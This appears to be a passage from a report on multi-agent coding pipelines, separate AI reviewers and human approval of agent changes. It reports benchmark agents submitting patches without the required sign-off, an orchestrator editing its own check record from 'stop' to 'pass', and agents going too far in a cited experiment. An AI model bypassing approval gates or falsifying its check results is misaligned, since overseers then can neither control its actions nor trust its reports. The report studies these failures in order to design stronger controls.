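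With GPT-6.1 Sol, the owners withheld their sign-off in 52 runs, and the CI owner submitted the patch anyway in 49 of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the owners withheld it in 68 runs, and the CI owner still submitted the patch in 64.

Waiting for sign-off and submitting without it both count as failed workflows, but submitting is worse. Waiting wastes money and delays good patches, but nothing ships without approval. Submitting without sign-off defeats the control, which was possible only because the benchmark's submission tool didn't check for it. A real merge gate should block such a patch, and the pipeline should escalate to a person after a few turns without progress.

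#### How far to trust the numbers

The evidence was missing largely because of a fault in the experiment. The software didn't give these owners their database tables, so they had only their notes. In earlier runs without this fault, the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 98% of the QA workflows, 100% of the security ones and 88% of the release ones. The newer models' workflow scores are therefore probably too low.

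Many patches also failed because of a trivial mismatch between the files the agents edited and the real ones. The agents worked on cut-down copies of the repositories, where each reconstructed source file began with a two-line comment that the real file doesn't have. A patch that includes part of this comment doesn't apply to the real repository. This affected 225 of the 328 patches that failed to apply, including 112 from Opus 5.5. Without those runs, the share of correct patches rises to about 43% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 38% for Opus 5.5 and 18% for DeepSeek, and much of the gap between the first two disappears.

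The cut-down repositories had a median of four files and 116 lines, which makes finding the right code much easier than in practice. Each model ran each scenario once, and 164 of the 250 scenarios came from a single project, Django. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues didn't give the same issues to a single agent, so the benchmark can't show whether dividing the duties made the code better or worse.

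### One agent or several on the same budget

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, did make that kind of comparison, though for agents that share the writing. They asked Codex to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents. On 30 randomly chosen tasks from one benchmark, ProgramBench, the average share of hidden tests passed was:

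| Model | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times as much |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times as much |

More than half of the GPT-6.1 Sol gain came from one task. At equal cost, a single agent matched or beat the team. For example, after spending $3 per task, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 76.0% of the tests and the team passed 1.0%, because a team has to connect its modules before the program works.

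Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent could get most of the benefit for less money. Subagents added 8.8 points and raised the cost by 275%, while telling a single agent to try out the original program before copying it added 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already checked its work for longer, subagents added only 2.8 points and the instruction didn't help. In much longer runs on three hard tasks, the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost on one of them.

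Abdo and Brom cite another comparison, from *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, in which agents translated a physics program from Fortran to C++. A simple loop of one author agent and one reviewer agent completed about as many files as a multi-agent workflow, at about a third of the cost per file. The loop kept a separate reviewer but dropped the parallel author agents, each of which had to read the same background material.

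The loop behind the one-third figure also used a different harness. In the only pair of runs with the same harness and model, both designs translated the same 15 files in 69 minutes. The loop cost $17.76, about 40% of the multi-agent workflow's $43.68. A second run of the loop, without notes saved from earlier sessions, cost about 65% as much per file as the multi-agent workflow. All these figures come from one translation task, in which the new code could be checked against the old program's results.

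Dividing a review among specialists may not be worth it either. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared a system of 18 specialized review agents with one agent that received all their instructions in a single prompt. They also compared a second pair of systems whose agents could use tools. The single agents did about as well or better, at lower cost. But all four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and other models judged most of the results.

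### What one separate reviewer adds

The best evidence for a separate reviewer comes from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used seven coding models to test 17 ways of checking an agent's work. In four of the 17, a critic started with a fresh context, examined the result and ran its own checks. The critic couldn't change the work, so the developer made any repairs.

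| Benchmark and method | Gain in tasks solved | Cost compared with no added checking |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times |
| Terminal-Bench, developer told its work isn't finished | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times |
| SWE-bench, separate critic | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |
| SWE-bench, developer told its work isn't finished | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |

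On SWE-bench, the developer gained about as much from checking its own work as from the critic, but at a much higher cost. The critic always ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, so part of its benefit may have come from using a different model. The gains varied, and a few combinations of model and critic did worse than having no critic.

Other studies found less improvement. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), developers that revised their code after one plain review passed 77% of a coding benchmark, and those with two reviewers passed 75%. Neither result was clearly different from the result with no reviewer. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a second pass over 500 patches by an agent that had been told not to run tests. It fixed eight patches and broke two, a net gain of six, and left 85 failing. It also edited 86 of the 405 patches that were correct both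 before and after the review.

The difference may lie in what the reviewer can check. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers working from unverified structured evidence caught more bad patches but also rejected more good ones. When given official test results, five of six reviewers improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. A team that pays for a reviewer should therefore make sure the reviewer can run the code.

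Reviewing less often also saves money. Xu and Chen point out that having a harness review every completed turn means paying for reviews of status updates and simple answers too. Starting the review when a pull request is ready avoids most of this expense.

### What the gated workflow recorded

Abdo and Brom's own study shows how the work of checking can grow. Their workflow takes a project through written specifications, plans and task lists, with a person's approval at each stage. They analysed nine pieces of work in seven projects, only four of which produced software. Five pieces were finished, and the other four had been interrupted or were still running, so the agents' total of 288 completed tasks out of 581 planned isn't a success rate.

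After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the files that had changed with those the tasks had declared. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and six of these came from a program that synchronizes files with cloud storage. The rules required work to stop each time, but the check stopped it in only four cases. In another case, the orchestrator recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry remained.

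The reviewer's instructions said that it would usually find no defects, but it reported at least one in 106 of 111 reviews. In three projects, repeat reviews that the workflow hadn't asked for used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of these repeats followed a review that found no problem serious enough to block the work, yet six of the 30 then found one in the revised document. Limiting every document to one review would have saved money but missed those findings. Abdo and Brom suggest, but didn't test, showing the user the cost and letting them decide whether to repeat a review.

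The study has no comparison with work done without these controls, and nobody confirmed that the reviewer's findings were real defects. It offers useful evidence of where the effort went, but can't show that the results were better.

### Can agents replace human review?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now do everything human reviewers do, including finding defects, enforcing standards and explaining changes to colleagues, at lower cost. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and Monperrus expects the queue to grow as agents write more code. People facing long, plausible changes will approve them without real scrutiny, so requiring their approval gives only an appearance of safety.

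Under the proposal, independent agents would review most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectures and regulated code for which "a named human must bear legal accountability". The LeadDev survey suggests that many organizations already depend on agents to check their own work.

Monperrus's position paper presents no new data, and it argues less convincingly for agents than against human review. Much of its evidence concerns whether agents can fix bugs, not whether they can notice what another agent has missed. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than chance at this. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree, but different models often make the same mistakes. The paper also calls agent reviews deterministic, but Jing's models often gave different answers to the same case.

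The criticism of human review is harder to dismiss. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by agents for about 23%, and visible human participation in 15.9%.

In repositories with pull requests from both people and agents, human participation was almost the same, at 30.8% and 30.1%, which suggests that people don't neglect agents' code in particular. But about 26% of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

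Duma and colleagues caution that a person may read a change without leaving a comment. They also counted short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, and they didn't measure the quality of the code. Their figures support the claim that people often don't visibly inspect agents' work, but don't show that agents inspect it well enough.

When people do take part in review, they may take longer if the code is AI-generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Asking people for approval more often doesn't reliably stop agents from going too far. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised agents and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

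A person's approval also makes clear who is responsible for a change, even if they find no bugs. Monperrus reserves this for regulated code, but customers and auditors may ask who is responsible for ordinary changes too. Bashi AI couldn't say who had decided on the merges that agents approved in its technical lead's name. It makes sense to ask people to approve fewer changes and give them time to examine those properly.

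### Which changes need full separation

A review is worth its cost if the damage it prevents exceeds what it costs to run and what it wastes through false alarms:

```
p × c × L > R + (1 - p) × f × D
```

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious defect, c is the share of such defects that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if one gets through. R is the cost of the review, f is the share of good changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and D is the cost of each wrong rejection.

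Suppose 2% of changes have a serious defect and the reviewer catches 30% of them. Each review costs $15, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes, which costs $50 each time, so the average total cost is about $20 per change. If a defect on an internal page costs $200, the review prevents an average loss of only $1.20 and isn't worth it. It is worth it for login code where a defect costs $50,000, because it prevents an average loss of $300. These numbers are invented, but the size of the possible loss will usually determine whether a review is worth it.

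| Type of change | Examples | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, or able to weaken other controls | Login, payments, deleting data, existing tests, CI configuration, merge rules, agent definitions | Separate credentials for writing and approving, a review that the repository starts, tests on the head commit, and approval from a person who neither wrote nor assigned the change |
| Ordinary product code | A new feature, or a fix that affects several components | One developer agent, one read-only reviewer that can run the code, tests on the head commit, and a person's approval if the reviewer objects or the tests don't cover the change |
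| Easy to notice and undo | Documentation, page styling, prototypes, internal reports | One agent, automatic tests and a quick way to restore the previous version |

Scientific code can also belong in the top row, because a wrong result may look plausible. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes agents updating part of GAMESS, a quantum chemistry program. The agents may comment on pull requests but not approve or merge them. Each merge needs a successful test run and approval from two people.

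A change is easy to undo only if restoring the old code also reverses the change's effects. Restoring the previous version can repair a broken page, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. The team should practise restoring a version before relying on it, and keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work.

The choice of row should depend on the files a change touches, and a person should set the rule in advance. A developer agent that classified its own work could label a payment change as routine, and engineers under pressure might do the same. In interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno and colleagues found that people's scrutiny of agents depended partly on time pressure and trust.

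#### What a very small team can do

Someone working alone can't get a second person's approval for every change, but can still keep an agent from releasing its own work. Suppose Maria runs a small website by herself:

1. She gives the agent its own GitHub account, without administrator rights, and keeps her own login off the machine or container where it runs.
2. She protects `main`, requiring her approval and a successful test run on the head commit. If she uses GitHub's Copilot agent, her approval doesn't count, so she requires only the tests and merges the work herself.
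3. She starts a read-only reviewer in a new session for anything beyond a trivial change, and reads every change to existing tests herself.
4. She releases risky changes to a few users first, with the previous version ready to restore.
5. She pays an outside developer to review the rare change that could lose customers' money or data.

The first two steps take perhaps an afternoon and add little to the cost of each change. Maria chose the task and will sometimes approve a bad change, but the agent can't merge one without her approval.
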